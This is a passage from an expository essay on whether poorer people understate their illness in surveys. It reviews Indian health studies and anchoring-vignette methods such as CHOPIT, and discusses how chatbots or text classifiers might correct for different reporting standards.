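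The angina and depression figures differ from the others because their standardised measures are also self-reports. Poor people were no more likely than rich people to say that a doctor had diagnosed them with angina. But when interviewers asked about chest pain, the poorest fifth described the symptoms of angina three times as often as the richest fifth. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that poor people keep quiet about what they feel.

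### When poorer people report more illness

Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested Sen's view in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?*, using three national surveys from between 1995 and 2004. They reasoned that if disadvantaged people fail to notice or mention illness, people with little schooling should report less of it, but they found the opposite. According to Srinivasan and colleagues, the odds of reporting sickness in the previous 15 days were about 2.5 times as high for people with no education as for those who had studied beyond secondary school, and the odds for the previous year were about 1.5 times as high. People with no education also rated their general health worse. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that self-reports deserve less scepticism.

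Subramanian also worked with Vellakkal on the 2013 study, which found probable underreporting among the poor. The two results are compatible, since a person can report a lot of sickness that no doctor has diagnosed.

Studies disagree about whether disadvantaged Indians report more illness. Srinivasan and colleagues also found, using data from 2014, that people of lower social and economic status report more. But *Horizontal inequity in outpatient care use and untreated morbidity*, which sorted people by household spending, found that richer Indians reported more illness in 2014, both under and over the age of 60. Srinivasan and colleagues also describe a study of Kerala in the 1990s, in which people in the highest spending group were 41% more likely to report illness than those in the lowest. The result seems to depend on whether researchers measure advantage by schooling or by money, and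 on what else they adjust for.

Even a consistent pattern would not settle the matter. Since a report equals felt harm minus understatement ($r = h - s$), the average difference between poor and rich people's reports is

$$\bar r_{\text{poor}} - \bar r_{\text{rich}} = (\bar h_{\text{poor}} - \bar h_{\text{rich}}) - (\bar s_{\text{poor}} - \bar s_{\text{rich}}).$$

If poor people suffer 4 points more than rich people on some scale, but understate their suffering by 1 point more, they will still report 3 points more suffering. The result from Subramanian and colleagues counts against an understatement large enough to make the least educated look healthiest, but it does not rule out a smaller one. With a smaller understatement, an AI system that compared the two groups' reports would rank them correctly but underestimate the difference.

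There is some evidence that poor people partly understate their ill health. *Does Reporting Heterogeneity Bias the Measurement of Health Disparities?* cites research in which gaps between rich and poor in developing countries tended to be larger for malnutrition and deaths than for self-reported health. Partial understatement by the poor would produce that pattern, but so might other things, because people judge their health by much more than whether they are malnourished.

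Defenders also point out that self-reports predict death. *Horizontal inequity in self-reported morbidity and untreated morbidity in India* cites a 1997 review of studies in which people's ratings of their own health nearly always improved predictions of who would die. The ratings therefore carry information, but people in different places may still mean different things by the same rating. If everyone in a village used "poor" only for very bad health, the sickest villagers would still give the worst ratings and die soonest, but the village would look too healthy when compared with a town that used the word less strictly.

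### Do poorer people mind the same illness less?

Jyani and colleagues asked 2,311 adults in five Indian states to judge ten imaginary health conditions each, which avoided the problem of differences in real illness. Each condition specified how severe a person's problems were with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety, from none to extreme.

They used a method called *time trade-off*. An interviewer asks someone to imagine living for ten years in a poor state of health, and then offers a shorter life in perfect health. The interviewer varies the length of the shorter life until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at $x$ years, the value of the poor state is $x/10$. A person who considers seven healthy years as good as ten years with the illness gives it a value of 0.7. People who mind a condition more will give up more years to avoid it, and so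 give it a lower value. (A version of the method allows values down to −1, for conditions that people consider worse than death.)

Income and education made no detectable difference to the values people gave the conditions. The average was 0.152 among the poorest fifth and 0.161 among the richest, a difference worth about a month of healthy life in ten years. If anything, the richest people minded the conditions slightly less. The average was 0.158 among people who could not read and 0.149 among those who could. Experience of illness did not make people more tolerant of it either. Respondents with a chronic ailment gave the same conditions values about 0.05 lower than healthy respondents did, which is worth about half a year of healthy life in ten years.

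The experiment by Jyani and colleagues is good evidence against one kind of changed evaluation, in which poverty leads people to mind illness less. It can't support their broader conclusion that social position plays no part in how people value their health, and that differences in reported illness therefore reflect real differences in health. Participants did not have to notice their own symptoms or decide whether to call them moderate or severe. The descriptions they were given used words such as "slight" and "severe", and poor people may picture something worse when they hear "severe pain". If they also minded any given pain less, the two differences could cancel out. The results also exclude 301 people who asked to be left out after failing to understand the task. If many of them had little schooling, the comparison by education is missing some of the people who matter most to it.

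The study also found large differences between states, which fit Sen's argument better than the study's conclusion suggests. After adjustment for age and other traits, people in Tamil Nadu gave conditions of the same severity values 0.2 lower than people in Haryana did, a difference equivalent to about two years of healthy life. In the surveys that Srinivasan and colleagues reviewed, Tamil Nadu is among the states with the most reported illness and Haryana among those with the least. Sen's original claim was about people brought up in a *community* with much disease and little medicine. If rich and poor neighbours learn the same standards, comparing them will miss the effect, but comparing states may reveal it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the study covers five states and its questionnaire came in several languages, so translation differences could account for part of the gap.

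### Illness, pain and life satisfaction

There is solid evidence that deprived people greatly underreport illness, at least when they are asked about diagnoses and the disease has few symptoms. This appears to happen more often because they lack testing and medical knowledge than because they habitually play harm down. Researchers still disagree about whether people with little schooling or money report less sickness in general.

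Sen makes an exception for pain. If someone feels pain, he writes, they are in pain, and no doctor can overrule them. But as with Asha and Ben, we still don't know how bad a pain someone means by "moderate".

The chest pain questions in Vellakkal and colleagues' survey largely avoided this difficulty. Interviewers asked whether the pain came on when walking uphill or hurrying, whether it went away on stopping, and where on a picture of the body it was, but not how bad it was. Poor people reported a lot of pain, some of which may have had nothing to do with the heart. In a test in Bangladesh, the full version of the questionnaire missed 47% of the angina cases that cardiologists diagnosed and wrongly flagged 11% of the people without angina. The survey is therefore evidence that poor people will mention pain when someone asks about it concretely, but it doesn't show whether they would rate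 the same pain as milder than richer people would. Researchers have used vignettes to try to find that out.

Sen's argument that people without hope come to want less also applies to life satisfaction, but it predates most life satisfaction data. In *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987), he also mentions the observation that a typical rural Indian woman, asked about her personal welfare, may not understand the question or may answer it for her whole family. If so, a high score from her might have nothing to do with low expectations.

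Surveys that follow the same people over time allow a more direct test. *Adaptation to Poverty in Long-Run Panel Data* (Clark, D'Ambrosio and Ghislandi, 2016) used an annual German survey of this kind. Life satisfaction fell when people became poor and showed little sign of recovering while they stayed poor. If they had gradually come to expect less, their reported satisfaction should have risen again, either because they minded their situation less or because they had started to use the scale differently. Some of this rise could still have been hidden if their circumstances kept getting worse, for instance as their savings ran out.

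These Germans, like the patients in the response-shift studies, had all once been better off, so the result may not apply to people born into poverty.

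## How do anchoring vignettes correct for different standards?

Asha calls her pain moderate and Ben calls his severe, but they may use those words for different levels of pain. If they both rate the pain of the same imaginary people, described in anchoring vignettes, the clinic can estimate how their standards differ and correct for the difference.

### Five people without clean water

King and colleagues developed the method to compare countries. In their example, interviewers ask people how much say they have over whether the government deals with the problems they care about. Respondents choose one of five answers, from "no say at all" to "unlimited say".

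They then use the same answers to rate five imaginary people who all lack clean drinking water but differ in what they can do about it. Alison and her neighbours support an opposition candidate who has promised to deal with the problem and looks likely to win. Imelda and her neighbours are collecting signatures for a petition to the political parties. Jane could vote for a party that promises clean water, but the government is certain to beat it. Toshiro's local leaders could help, but they said that industrial development matters more. Moses can't vote, believes nobody in the government cares, and suffers in silence.

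Researchers then replace each self-rating with its place among the ratings that the same person gave to the vignettes. A woman who says that she has "little say" and Moses has "some say" is placing herself below Moses, whatever she means by "some". Let $y_i$ be person $i$'s self-rating and $z_{i1} < \dots < z_{iJ}$ their ratings of the $J$ vignettes, from lowest to highest. The person's position is

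$$C_i=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } y_i<z_{i1}\\ 2 & \text{if } y_i=z_{i1}\\ 3 & \text{if } z_{i1}<y_i<z_{i2}\\ \;\vdots & \\ 2J+1 & \text{if } y_i>z_{iJ}.\end{cases}$$

A self-rating can take $2J+1$ positions because it can match any of the $J$ vignettes or fall into one of the $J+1$ gaps around them. Five vignettes therefore give 11 positions.

In June 2002, King and colleagues put these questions to 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 people in three Mexican ones. In the raw answers, the Chinese respondents reported having more say in government than the Mexican respondents did. That is hard to believe, since Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party in an election widely regarded as free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. After correction, Mexico ranked higher. 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own say in government lower than Moses's.

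The researchers had no independent measure of political say to check the correction against, so support for it comes from what was already known about the two countries. The provinces were only roughly representative, since the survey was a trial run for larger ones. Some Chinese respondents may have been afraid to admit how little say they had. If that fear inflated only their self-ratings, it would have made China's corrected positions too high, so it can't explain why China fell behind after the correction.

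Zhou (2024), in *Do people in authoritarian countries have lower standards when evaluating their governments?*, used vignettes in China, Vietnam, Russia, Mexico and the United States. People in authoritarian countries tended to apply lower standards when rating political trust and government responsiveness. However, a follow-up survey in Beijing and Taipei suggested that fast economic growth, rather than authoritarian rule, lowers standards. If so, low standards don't reliably indicate lasting hardship, because people whose lives have improved quickly may have them too.

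### Asha and Ben rate two other patients

The pain clinic could use the same method with two vignettes. Rosa's back aches after a day on her feet, but the ache is gone by morning. Dev's back pain wakes him most nights, and he can no longer carry his shopping home. Suppose that Rosa's harm is 1.5 and Dev's is 4.8, on the scale that puts Asha at 7 and Ben at 5. With the thresholds they had before, Asha and Ben would answer as follows:

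| | Rosa (1.5) | Dev (4.8) | Themselves | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | none | mild | moderate | 5 of 5 |
| Ben | mild | severe | severe | 4 of 5 |

Asha rates herself as worse off than Dev, while Ben rates himself the same as Dev. This reverses the ranking, so Asha gets the place, even though the clinic never learns anyone's thresholds.

The clinic is right to put Asha first, but partly by luck. Ben uses "severe" for anything between 4.5 and 7, so his answers show only that he and Dev are both in that range. If Asha's harm were 5.2 and Ben's were 6.5, they would give exactly the same six answers, and the method would still put Asha first, wrongly. Wand (2013), in *Credible Comparisons Using Interpersonally Incomparable Data*, points out that vignettes remove the assumption that everyone uses the scale in the same way, but credible comparisons then need new assumptions.

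A finer scale reduces this problem. A slider from 0 to 100 did little for Asha when the clinic had only self-ratings, but it becomes useful once there are vignettes to compare them with. King and colleagues describe a simple case in which each person may shift or stretch the scale, but does so evenly along its whole length. A person's level is then

$$\frac{y_i - z_{i1}}{z_{i2} - z_{i1}},$$

which puts Rosa at 0 and Dev at 1. Suppose Asha puts herself at 45, Rosa at 1 and Dev at 27, while Ben puts himself at 65, Rosa at 30 and Dev at 63. Asha's level is 44/26, or about 1.7, and Ben's is 35/33, or about 1.1. Asha is well past Dev and Ben is only just past him, which is correct.

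The vignettes also need to describe levels of harm close to those of the people they are meant to separate. If Dev's harm were 3 instead of 4.8, Asha and Ben would both rate themselves as worse off than him and tie at position 5. King (2007), in *Anchoring Vignettes for Interpersonally Incomparable Survey Responses*, gives the example of a character who ran two marathons last week, which would not help researchers distinguish between ordinary respondents. King and colleagues found that two or three vignettes provide much of the benefit if they are near people's own levels.

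### Response consistency and vignette equivalence

The method assumes *response consistency*, meaning that people judge themselves and the vignette characters by the same thresholds. The clinic relies on this when it infers Asha's standards from her ratings of Rosa and Dev and applies them to her rating of herself. If Asha is stoical only about her own pain, she might call Rosa's pain mild and Dev's severe, as Ben does, but still call her own moderate. That would put her at position 3, and the clinic would again put Ben ahead of her.

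It also assumes *vignette equivalence*, which means that everyone understands a vignette as describing the same level of harm. Otherwise, Asha and Ben might disagree about Dev because they imagine his pain differently, not because they use words differently. King and colleagues found a failure of this kind when they considered using the ability to run 20 km as a sign of good health. Some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill, and so less healthy than someone who could run only 5 km.

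Changed evaluation can also undermine vignette equivalence. If years of pain have led Asha to mind broken nights less, she may sincerely believe that Dev isn't suffering much. The clinic would mistake her belief for a high reporting threshold and overestimate her suffering.

Well-written vignettes make both assumptions more plausible. King and colleagues recommend describing the character's level in concrete terms and otherwise encouraging respondents to think of someone like themselves, for example by using names that match their culture and sex. *Predictors of self-rated health in older adults*, a recent Swedish study, used four vignettes that described fatigue, pain and enjoyment of life without naming any diseases. It cites earlier research suggesting that general descriptions are less likely to violate either assumption. *Ensuring cross-cultural data comparability by means of anchoring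 vignettes* applied the method to refugees, whose position is closer to Asha's than most survey respondents' is. The refugees rated their own last visit to a doctor and several imaginary visits, such as one in which the patient waited for hours.

### When people tie or reverse the vignettes

Real answers are often less tidy than Asha's. If she had called both Rosa and Dev "mild", her own "moderate" would still put her above them, at position 5. But if she had also called herself "mild", she could be at position 2, 3 or 4. Someone who rates Rosa "severe", Dev "mild" and themselves "moderate" could be at any of the five positions, because they have reversed the intended order of the vignettes.

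Wand, King and Lau describe four ways to handle such cases in *anchors*, a guide to software for the method. Researchers can leave these people out, or split each person's count equally among the possible positions. King and colleagues split the count in the original study, although King later called this "wrong, but simple" in his slides. Researchers can also use traits such as age and education to estimate how likely each position is. Finally, they can choose the positions that bunch people together as much as possible, which shows how little the vignettes might distinguish between people in the worst case. A clinic can't leave Asha out, so it would have to use one of the other options or ask her again.

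These problems are common. In Wand and colleagues' example, 3,500 people rated six characters on how freely they could criticise their government. Only 773 gave at least two different ratings and never reversed the intended order. When the researchers swapped two pairs of neighbouring vignettes to match what most people thought, the number rose to 1,246. More vignettes don't always give a clearer answer. With four of the six, 1,013 people still had a range of possible positions instead of a single one, and using all six almost doubled the number of ties.

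### The statistical version

The simple method also lengthens the survey, because everyone has to rate every vignette. King (2008), in *Interpersonal and Cross-Cultural Incomparability in Survey Research*, puts the increase at 5 to 12 questions for each original question. A statistical version, the *compound hierarchical ordered probit* (CHOPIT), lets researchers ask only some respondents about the vignettes, then estimate everyone else's thresholds from their traits.

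CHOPIT keeps the threshold model described earlier, in which a person's traits affect both their felt harm $h_i$ and their thresholds $\tau_i^k$, and adds an equation for the vignettes. If vignette $j$ describes harm at level $\theta_j$, person $i$ perceives it as

$$v_{ij} = \theta_j + u_{ij},$$

where $u_{ij}$ is random error, and gives answer $k$ when $\tau_i^{k-1} < v_{ij} < \tau_i^k$. The level $\theta_j$ has no subscript $i$ because vignette equivalence makes it the same for everyone. The thresholds are the ones that apply to the self-rating, because of response consistency.

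Suppose poverty increases felt harm by $b$ and raises every threshold by $g$. Set the average harm of richer people at 0, and let $t$ be their threshold for "mild". The probability that a poor person answers "none" about themselves is

$$\Phi(t + g - b),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Self-ratings therefore reveal only the difference $g - b$. The probability that the same person answers "none" about a vignette is

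$$\Phi\left(\frac{t + g - \theta_j}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of the error in perceiving vignettes. This expression doesn't contain $b$, since the poor person's own suffering makes no difference to the character's. Comparing how rich and poor people rate the vignettes therefore gives an estimate of $g$, and the self-ratings then give $b$. If rich and poor people describe themselves identically, but the vignettes show that poor people's thresholds are 0.5 higher, then poor people's felt harm must also be 0.5 higher.

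This solves the problem of the same traits affecting both harm and thresholds. One vignette is enough in principle, though King and colleagues normally advise using more.

For China and Mexico, CHOPIT gives the same result as the simple method. King and colleagues first used an ordinary ordered probit, which gives everyone the same thresholds, and adjusted for age, sex and education. It put the Chinese 0.67 standard deviations above the Mexicans in political say, whereas CHOPIT put them 0.36 below. Chinese respondents had lower thresholds for every answer, so they reported "a little" say or "a lot" at lower levels of influence. CHOPIT's estimates also ranked the five characters from Alison down to Moses, as intended, even though their order was not an input to the model.

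King and colleagues also tested the method on eyesight, where they could compare the result with a measurement. Surveys asked 9,484 people in China and 1,183 in Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognising someone they knew across a road. The ordinary model showed no real difference between the countries, but CHOPIT showed that Chinese respondents had worse sight by 0.46 standard deviations. An eye chart test also showed worse sight in China. At 6 metres, the average Chinese respondent saw about as well as a person with normal sight would at 10.8 metres, compared with 8.0 metres for the average Slovak. The test confirms the direction of the correction but not its size, because it uses a different scale. The eyesight result is better evidence for the pain clinic than the political example is, since it concerns a health problem that people with poorer care described too mildly.

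However, CHOPIT has a disadvantage for individuals like Asha, because it predicts the same thresholds for everyone with the same recorded traits. Asha's standards come from a family where everybody worked through pain. If the clinic has recorded only her age and district, CHOPIT will give her the thresholds of a typical patient of that age from that district, whereas the simple method uses her own ratings of Rosa and Dev.

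### Asking vignettes in a conversation

No AI system appears to have used anchoring vignettes to correct people's reports of their own distress, but a chatbot that did so would be fairly easy to build. After Asha had rated her pain, it could describe Rosa and Dev in random order, ask her to rate their pain using the same words, and work out where her own rating falls relative to theirs.

*ConvScale* (2026) describes an AI interviewer that works through a standard questionnaire in ordinary conversation. After each reply, a planner decides whether to ask more about the current item or move on. The system then scores each item from what the person said. A developer could adapt this system to correct for different standards by adding vignettes after the items where those differences matter most.

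Chatbots have discussed vignettes with people for other purposes. In *Exploring the Human-LLM Synergy in Advancing Theory-driven Qualitative Analysis* (2024), a chatbot told participants about Avery, an imaginary person with symptoms of depression, to study attitudes to mental illness. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), people read about a contested public situation, such as the boycott of a bakery, before an AI interviewer asked for their views. Neither system used the answers to adjust people's self-ratings.

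*Improving Anchoring Vignettes* reports experiments, in a telephone survey and an online one, in which people gave less consistent and less informative answers when they compared themselves directly with a vignette than when they rated themselves and the vignette separately. This is a reason for the chatbot not to ask Asha whether her pain is worse than Dev's, though that might seem simpler. King and colleagues also tried asking people to choose the vignette closest to their own level, which worked less well, partly because people found it hard to keep all the vignettes in mind. They recommend asking for the self-rating first, but *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* argues that hearing the vignettes first can be useful because it makes the question's meaning clearer.

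A triage chatbot also should not ask someone with crushing chest pain to rate vignettes. For less urgent problems, a service could ask a sample of its users to rate them and use CHOPIT to adjust everyone else's ratings of their own symptoms.

Developers could save money by having AI models play the patients who rate the vignettes, but simulated patients can vary less than real ones. *The Average Patient* (2026) reports that when researchers interviewed simulated psychiatric patients with an assigned severity of depression, 97.5 to 100% of the interviews showed all eight of the symptoms considered. Only 49 to 85% of real people with the same total scores had all eight. If simulated patients also vary too little in how they use words, they will hide the differences in standards that the vignettes are supposed to find.

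### Calibrating a text classifier

Other systems estimate distress from messages people have already written, with no chance to question the writers. Their developers could instead ask people from different groups to describe the same situation in their own words. Suppose tenants on two estates watch a film of a damp flat, and a classifier scores the first group's descriptions at 3 out of 10 for distress and the second group's at 5. Both groups saw the same flat, so the gap must come from how they judged it or wrote about it, or from how the classifier scores their descriptions.

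With a second film, of a flat with only minor problems, the developers could apply the slider formula to text. Let $f$ be the classifier's score for a tenant's message about her own home, and let $\bar f_g^{\,\text{minor}}$ and $\bar f_g^{\,\text{serious}}$ be the average scores for her group's descriptions of the two films. Her corrected score is

$$\frac{f - \bar f_g^{\,\text{minor}}}{\bar f_g^{\,\text{serious}} - \bar f_g^{\,\text{minor}}}.$$

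This is another proposal, and it relies on the same two assumptions. Response consistency looks especially doubtful here because a tenant describing a film has nothing to gain or be ashamed of, but she may fear losing her home when she writes to her landlord.

Existing data show that people from different places can label the same thing very differently. In *CULEMO* (2025), annotators in several countries labelled the emotions that the same events evoked, and "neutral" made up 87% of the German labels but only 50.5% of the English ones. The annotators chose these labels from a list, but the correction requires people's own words. *See It from My Perspective* (2024) uses a collection in which English and Chinese speakers labelled their emotional responses to 80,000 artworks and wrote down their reasons. But the same event or painting may actually make one group happy and another sad, so neither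 source can be used to separate differences in wording from differences in feeling. The art collection also doesn't describe hardship.

*Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (Pichardo, 2026) uses a method that sounds similar but would not correct Asha's understatement. It turns text into a rating by comparing it with fixed statements, one for each point on the scale. The statements are the same for every writer, so if Asha writes that her pain is manageable, she gets the same score as anyone else who writes that. A more promising method comes from *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, in which Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave a language model people's ratings and written explanations and had it produce new scores using a common rubric. They tested this on ratings of a question-answering system, not on pain. If Asha explained that she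 hadn't slept through the night for years, such a model could score the lost sleep instead of the word "moderate", but it could not account for symptoms she left out.

Developers could also calibrate the ratings they use to train models. The user who gives top marks to poor medical advice because she has never had better could rate a few standard replies that doctors had already judged. If she gave full marks to a bad one, her full marks for other replies would be weak evidence that those were good. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) addresses a related problem in ratings of unsafe content, where some people may use only the ends of the scale and others may cluster around a few scores. It assesses raters by whether their scores rank violations by severity and distinguish between levels of severity. A lenient rater can do well on both counts, so developers would still need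 replies of known quality to measure her leniency.

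## When do vignettes fail, and do other calibration questions do better?

Vignettes don't help Asha if she has low standards only for herself. If she rates Rosa and Dev as Ben does but still calls her own pain moderate, Ben gets the place.

CHOPIT has the same weakness. Suppose hardship increases people's felt harm by $b$, raises the thresholds they apply to themselves by $g_{\text{self}}$, and raises the thresholds they apply to vignette characters by $g_{\text{other}}$. Self-ratings reveal only $b - g_{\text{self}}$. Researchers add back the difference they find in the vignette ratings, so their estimate of the extra harm is

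$$\hat b = b - g_{\text{self}} + g_{\text{other}}.$$

If $b$ is 1 and $g_{\text{self}}$ is 0.6, an uncorrected comparison shows extra harm of only 0.4. The correction gives the right answer if $g_{\text{other}}$ is also 0.6. It recovers half of the missing harm if $g_{\text{other}}$ is 0.3, and none of it if $g_{\text{other}}$ is 0. Hardship might make people more sympathetic to others in pain, which would make $g_{\text{other}}$ negative. The corrected figure would then be further from the truth than the uncorrected one.

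People may judge themselves differently from the people in vignettes. *Promises and Pitfalls of Anchoring Vignettes in Health Survey Research* (Grol-Prokopczyk, Verdes-Tennant and colleagues, 2015) cites interviews which suggest that young respondents may use a different scale for themselves because they have a higher threshold for minor ailments than the average person. The error can also go the other way, since people who are out of work may feel some pressure to describe their own health as worse than it is but have no reason to exaggerate an imaginary person's illness.

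Vignettes also can't detect changed evaluation. Suppose a third applicant, Mina, has the same condition as Asha but has come to mind it less, so her felt harm is 4. She applies Ben's thresholds to everyone, including herself, so she calls Rosa's pain mild, Dev's severe and her own moderate. Asha gave the same answers, but she is understating her suffering, while Mina is describing hers accurately. More vignettes would not separate them, because they judge other people's pain the same way.

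### Testing the two assumptions

Early checks of vignette equivalence mostly tested whether people ranked the characters in the intended order. This is a weak test, since two respondents can agree that one character is worse off than another and still disagree about how badly off each character is. *Slipping Anchor?* (Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and O'Donnell, 2011) proposed a stricter test. If everyone understands the vignettes the same way, the perceived distance between any two of them should be the same in every group. Researchers fix one vignette at zero, estimate where each group places the others, and check whether the distances differ between groups.

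Vignette equivalence can fail even when patients agree on the distances between vignettes, so comparing distances can reject it but not prove it. On the clinic's scale, Rosa and Dev are 3.3 points apart. If years of pain led some patients to see both of them as 1 point less badly off, the distance would still be 3.3 and the test would miss the shift. Adapting to hardship could easily produce this pattern.

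Testing response consistency normally requires an objective measure. Suppose two groups walk equally fast, but one reports more difficulty in moving around. Researchers attribute the difference to the thresholds that people apply to themselves, and compare these with the thresholds implied by their vignette ratings. Bago d'Uva and colleagues used this approach with older people in England. In *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior amongst adults*, Hirve, Gómez-Olivé and colleagues (2013) used data on people aged 50 and over from a World Health Organization (WHO) ageing study. They tested vignette equivalence at eight sites in Africa and Asia, but could test response consistency only at the three with objective measures, in Ghana, South Africa and India. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues tested WHO health vignettes on 52,388 people in ten countries, and similar vignettes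 on 4,528 people in a US survey.

This test can't be used for pain, where the clinic needs it most, because pain has no objective measure to compare with. In *Specification and testing of hierarchical ordered response models with anchoring vignettes*, Greene, Harris and colleagues (2020) developed a test that needs only the self-ratings and the vignette ratings. They applied it to pain reports from 3,802 people aged 50 to 80 in eight European countries, who had each rated three vignette characters. The three vignettes can be used in seven combinations, from any single one to all three.

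| | What people rated | Vignette equivalence | Response consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bago d'Uva and colleagues | Physical and mental functioning | Failed for both | Failed for both, but mental functioning passed a weaker test |
| Hirve and colleagues | Mobility, memory and learning | Failed between countries, and within four or five of the eight sites, depending on the question | Failed at all three sites with objective measures |
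| Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues | Several aspects of health | Failed between countries and between social groups | Encouraging results |
| Greene and colleagues | Pain | Failed for four of the seven sets | Failed for all seven sets |

All four studies found violations of vignette equivalence. Grol-Prokopczyk and colleagues conclude that the vignettes they tested do not make people's answers comparable. In their example, a character sees a doctor once a year. Readers in a rich country may take this for a sensible check-up, while readers in a poor country may think the character must be ill.

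A failed test doesn't show how large the error is, because in a sample of thousands even a small difference can be statistically significant. When Hirve and colleagues plotted where people at each site placed the mobility characters, the sites differed little. They differed more on the memory characters. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in Ghana gave the character with the worst memory an average of 4.75, while people at the Indian site gave an average of 3.33, slightly less than they gave the character who was meant to be second worst.

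The results for response consistency are harder to interpret. Hirve and colleagues had to assume that their tests of walking speed and grip strength captured everything relevant about a person's mobility. If the tests missed a bad knee, for example, the method would count its effect as a difference in thresholds. They also had objective mobility measures for only 293 people across three sites, 40 of them in India.

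Greene and colleagues avoid that problem, but their results depend heavily on their statistical model, including the curved formula for the thresholds. Their test for response consistency also assumes vignette equivalence. In simulations, response consistency often failed the test when only vignette equivalence was wrong. The failure for all seven sets is therefore good evidence that something is wrong with the correction for pain, but not that people rate themselves by different standards than they use for the vignettes. Greene and colleagues suspect that vignette equivalence is the bigger problem in practice.

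Changing the statistical model may help a little. *Testing the specifications of parametric models using anchoring vignettes* (2014) reports that the standard version of CHOPIT failed a test in all six areas of health examined, while an extended version did better. But no change to the model can supply information missing from the ratings, such as whether Asha is stoical or Mina has adapted.

A bad correction can also be worse than none. *Anchoring vignette* (Chen, 2022) tested vignettes with personality questionnaires in China and the United States and found that violations of vignette equivalence reduced the quality of the corrected scores. Questionnaires that made people choose between statements, instead of rating each one, reduced bias more than vignettes did.

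### The character's age and sex

Researchers often ask people to imagine that a vignette character shares their age and background, but older people do not always seem to follow this instruction. In some earlier studies, they rated the characters' health more harshly than younger people did, as if the characters were young. Correcting for these harsher ratings led to the implausible result that health does not decline with age.

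Grol-Prokopczyk (2014), in *Age and Sex Effects in Anchoring Vignette Studies*, tested this in an experiment with 1,765 Americans. Half of them read vignettes that gave each character an age close to their own. The others were told only in a short introduction that the characters were "people your age". Neither group showed the earlier problem, and the two groups' ratings did not differ detectably. A chatbot could therefore probably use either wording, though stating the age in each vignette is safer because people may forget the introduction.

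The experiment also gave half of the respondents male characters and the other half female ones. Respondents rated the male characters' health lower by 0.06 standard deviations of the model's random variation. One vignette, about a character with headaches, accounted for the difference. Grol-Prokopczyk suggests that people may think a man with headaches is less healthy because headaches are more common among women. The respondent's own sex mattered more, with women rating the characters' health 0.14 standard deviations higher than men did.

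Grol-Prokopczyk did not vary the characters' backgrounds, which might matter more to Asha than age or sex. If she pictures Dev as one of her relatives, she may expect him to work through his pain as she does. Her rating of him would then reflect her low standards, and the clinic could correct for them. But if she pictures him as a patient like Ben, her rating would not reflect those standards.

### Do poorer people describe the same harm more mildly?

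If hardship raises people's thresholds, those with less money or schooling should rate a vignette character's suffering as milder. The evidence is mixed. In the European data that Greene and colleagues used, 22% of people without post-school education said the character with the middle level of pain had mild pain or none, compared with 15% of people with post-school education. For the character in the most pain, the figures were 6.3% and 3.8%. The two groups did not clearly differ on the character in the least pain.

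These ratings fit expectation-driven underreporting, but correcting for them only slightly changed the comparison of people's own pain. Before correction, people with post-school education had 0.13 less pain on the model's scale than people without it. After correction with the mildest vignette, the gap was 0.17. The increase is smaller than the margin of error of either estimate, and the correction relies on assumptions that failed the researchers' own test.

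Hanandita and Tampubolon found a similar pattern among older Indonesians. Correction increased the health advantage of educated people in all six areas they studied, which suggests that less educated people had been understating their problems. But an earlier study of Indonesians of all ages had found the opposite. Hanandita and Tampubolon think their simpler vignettes, narrower age range or newer data could explain the difference.

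In the United States, less educated people seem to rate the same health as worse than more educated people do. Grol-Prokopczyk found that, compared with high school graduates, people who had not finished high school rated the health of the characters in the vignettes 0.16 lower, and people with a university degree rated it 0.14 higher. Black and Hispanic respondents gave lower ratings than white respondents, by 0.42 and 0.28 respectively. Income showed no steady pattern. Some of these differences may come from how people understood the vignettes. Still, they are a strong reason not to build an AI system that automatically raises its harm estimates for disadvantaged people on the assumption that they understate harm. For Americans without a high school education, raising estimates could add to an existing error.

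The World Bank's *Living Standards Measurement Study* included vignettes in household surveys in Tajikistan, Guatemala and Tanzania, asking people to rate the economic welfare of imaginary households as well as their own. In *Frame-of-Reference Bias in Subjective Welfare Regressions*, Beegle, Himelein and Ravallion report that people in Tajikistan used the scale differently, but that this hardly biased the estimated relationship between economic circumstances and how well off people felt. Ravallion, Himelein and Beegle (2016) reached similar conclusions for all three countries in *Can Subjective Questions on Economic Welfare Be Trusted?* They doubt that the share of people who call themselves poor means much, but found only small biases when they estimated how different circumstances affect welfare.

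These results are compatible because bias in a relationship depends on *who* uses the scale differently. Let a report again equal felt harm minus understatement ($r = h - s$), and let $x$ be income. The estimated effect of income on reports is

$$\frac{\mathrm{cov}(r,x)}{\mathrm{var}(x)}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}(h,x)}{\mathrm{var}(x)}-\frac{\mathrm{cov}(s,x)}{\mathrm{var}(x)}.$$

If understatement varies a lot between people but has little to do with income, the last term is close to zero and the estimate is about right. An AI system that used the reports to compare the average harm to rich and poor people would then make little error, but it could still rank Asha behind Ben.

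This is the best evidence so far that poor people do not use scales very differently from richer people in the same country, at least when they rate their economic welfare. But it has the same limitation as the clinic's vignettes. If poor people have low standards only for their own households, their ratings of imaginary households will not show it. Comparing rich and poor neighbours also will not reveal low standards that their whole community shares.

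### Rating the darkness of a circle

Pictures can make vignettes easier to understand. *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes* (Hu, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested images showing different levels of health, partly because written vignettes take time to read and often violate the method's assumptions. But people may still disagree about how much the person in a picture is suffering.

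Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, therefore also used calibration questions unrelated to suffering. For example, they showed people three circles and asked how dark each one was, on a slider from 0 to 100. Everyone sees the same circles, so if one person consistently gives higher numbers than another, they probably use the slider differently. The survey had 33 questions about people's own well-being and 18 calibration questions, some of them vignettes. The main sample was 3,358 workers on MTurk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks.

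The method describes how each person uses the scale with two numbers. The *shifter* $a_i$ moves all of a person's answers up or down, and the *stretcher* $m_i$ spreads them out or squeezes them together. In simplified form, person $i$'s answer to question $q$ is

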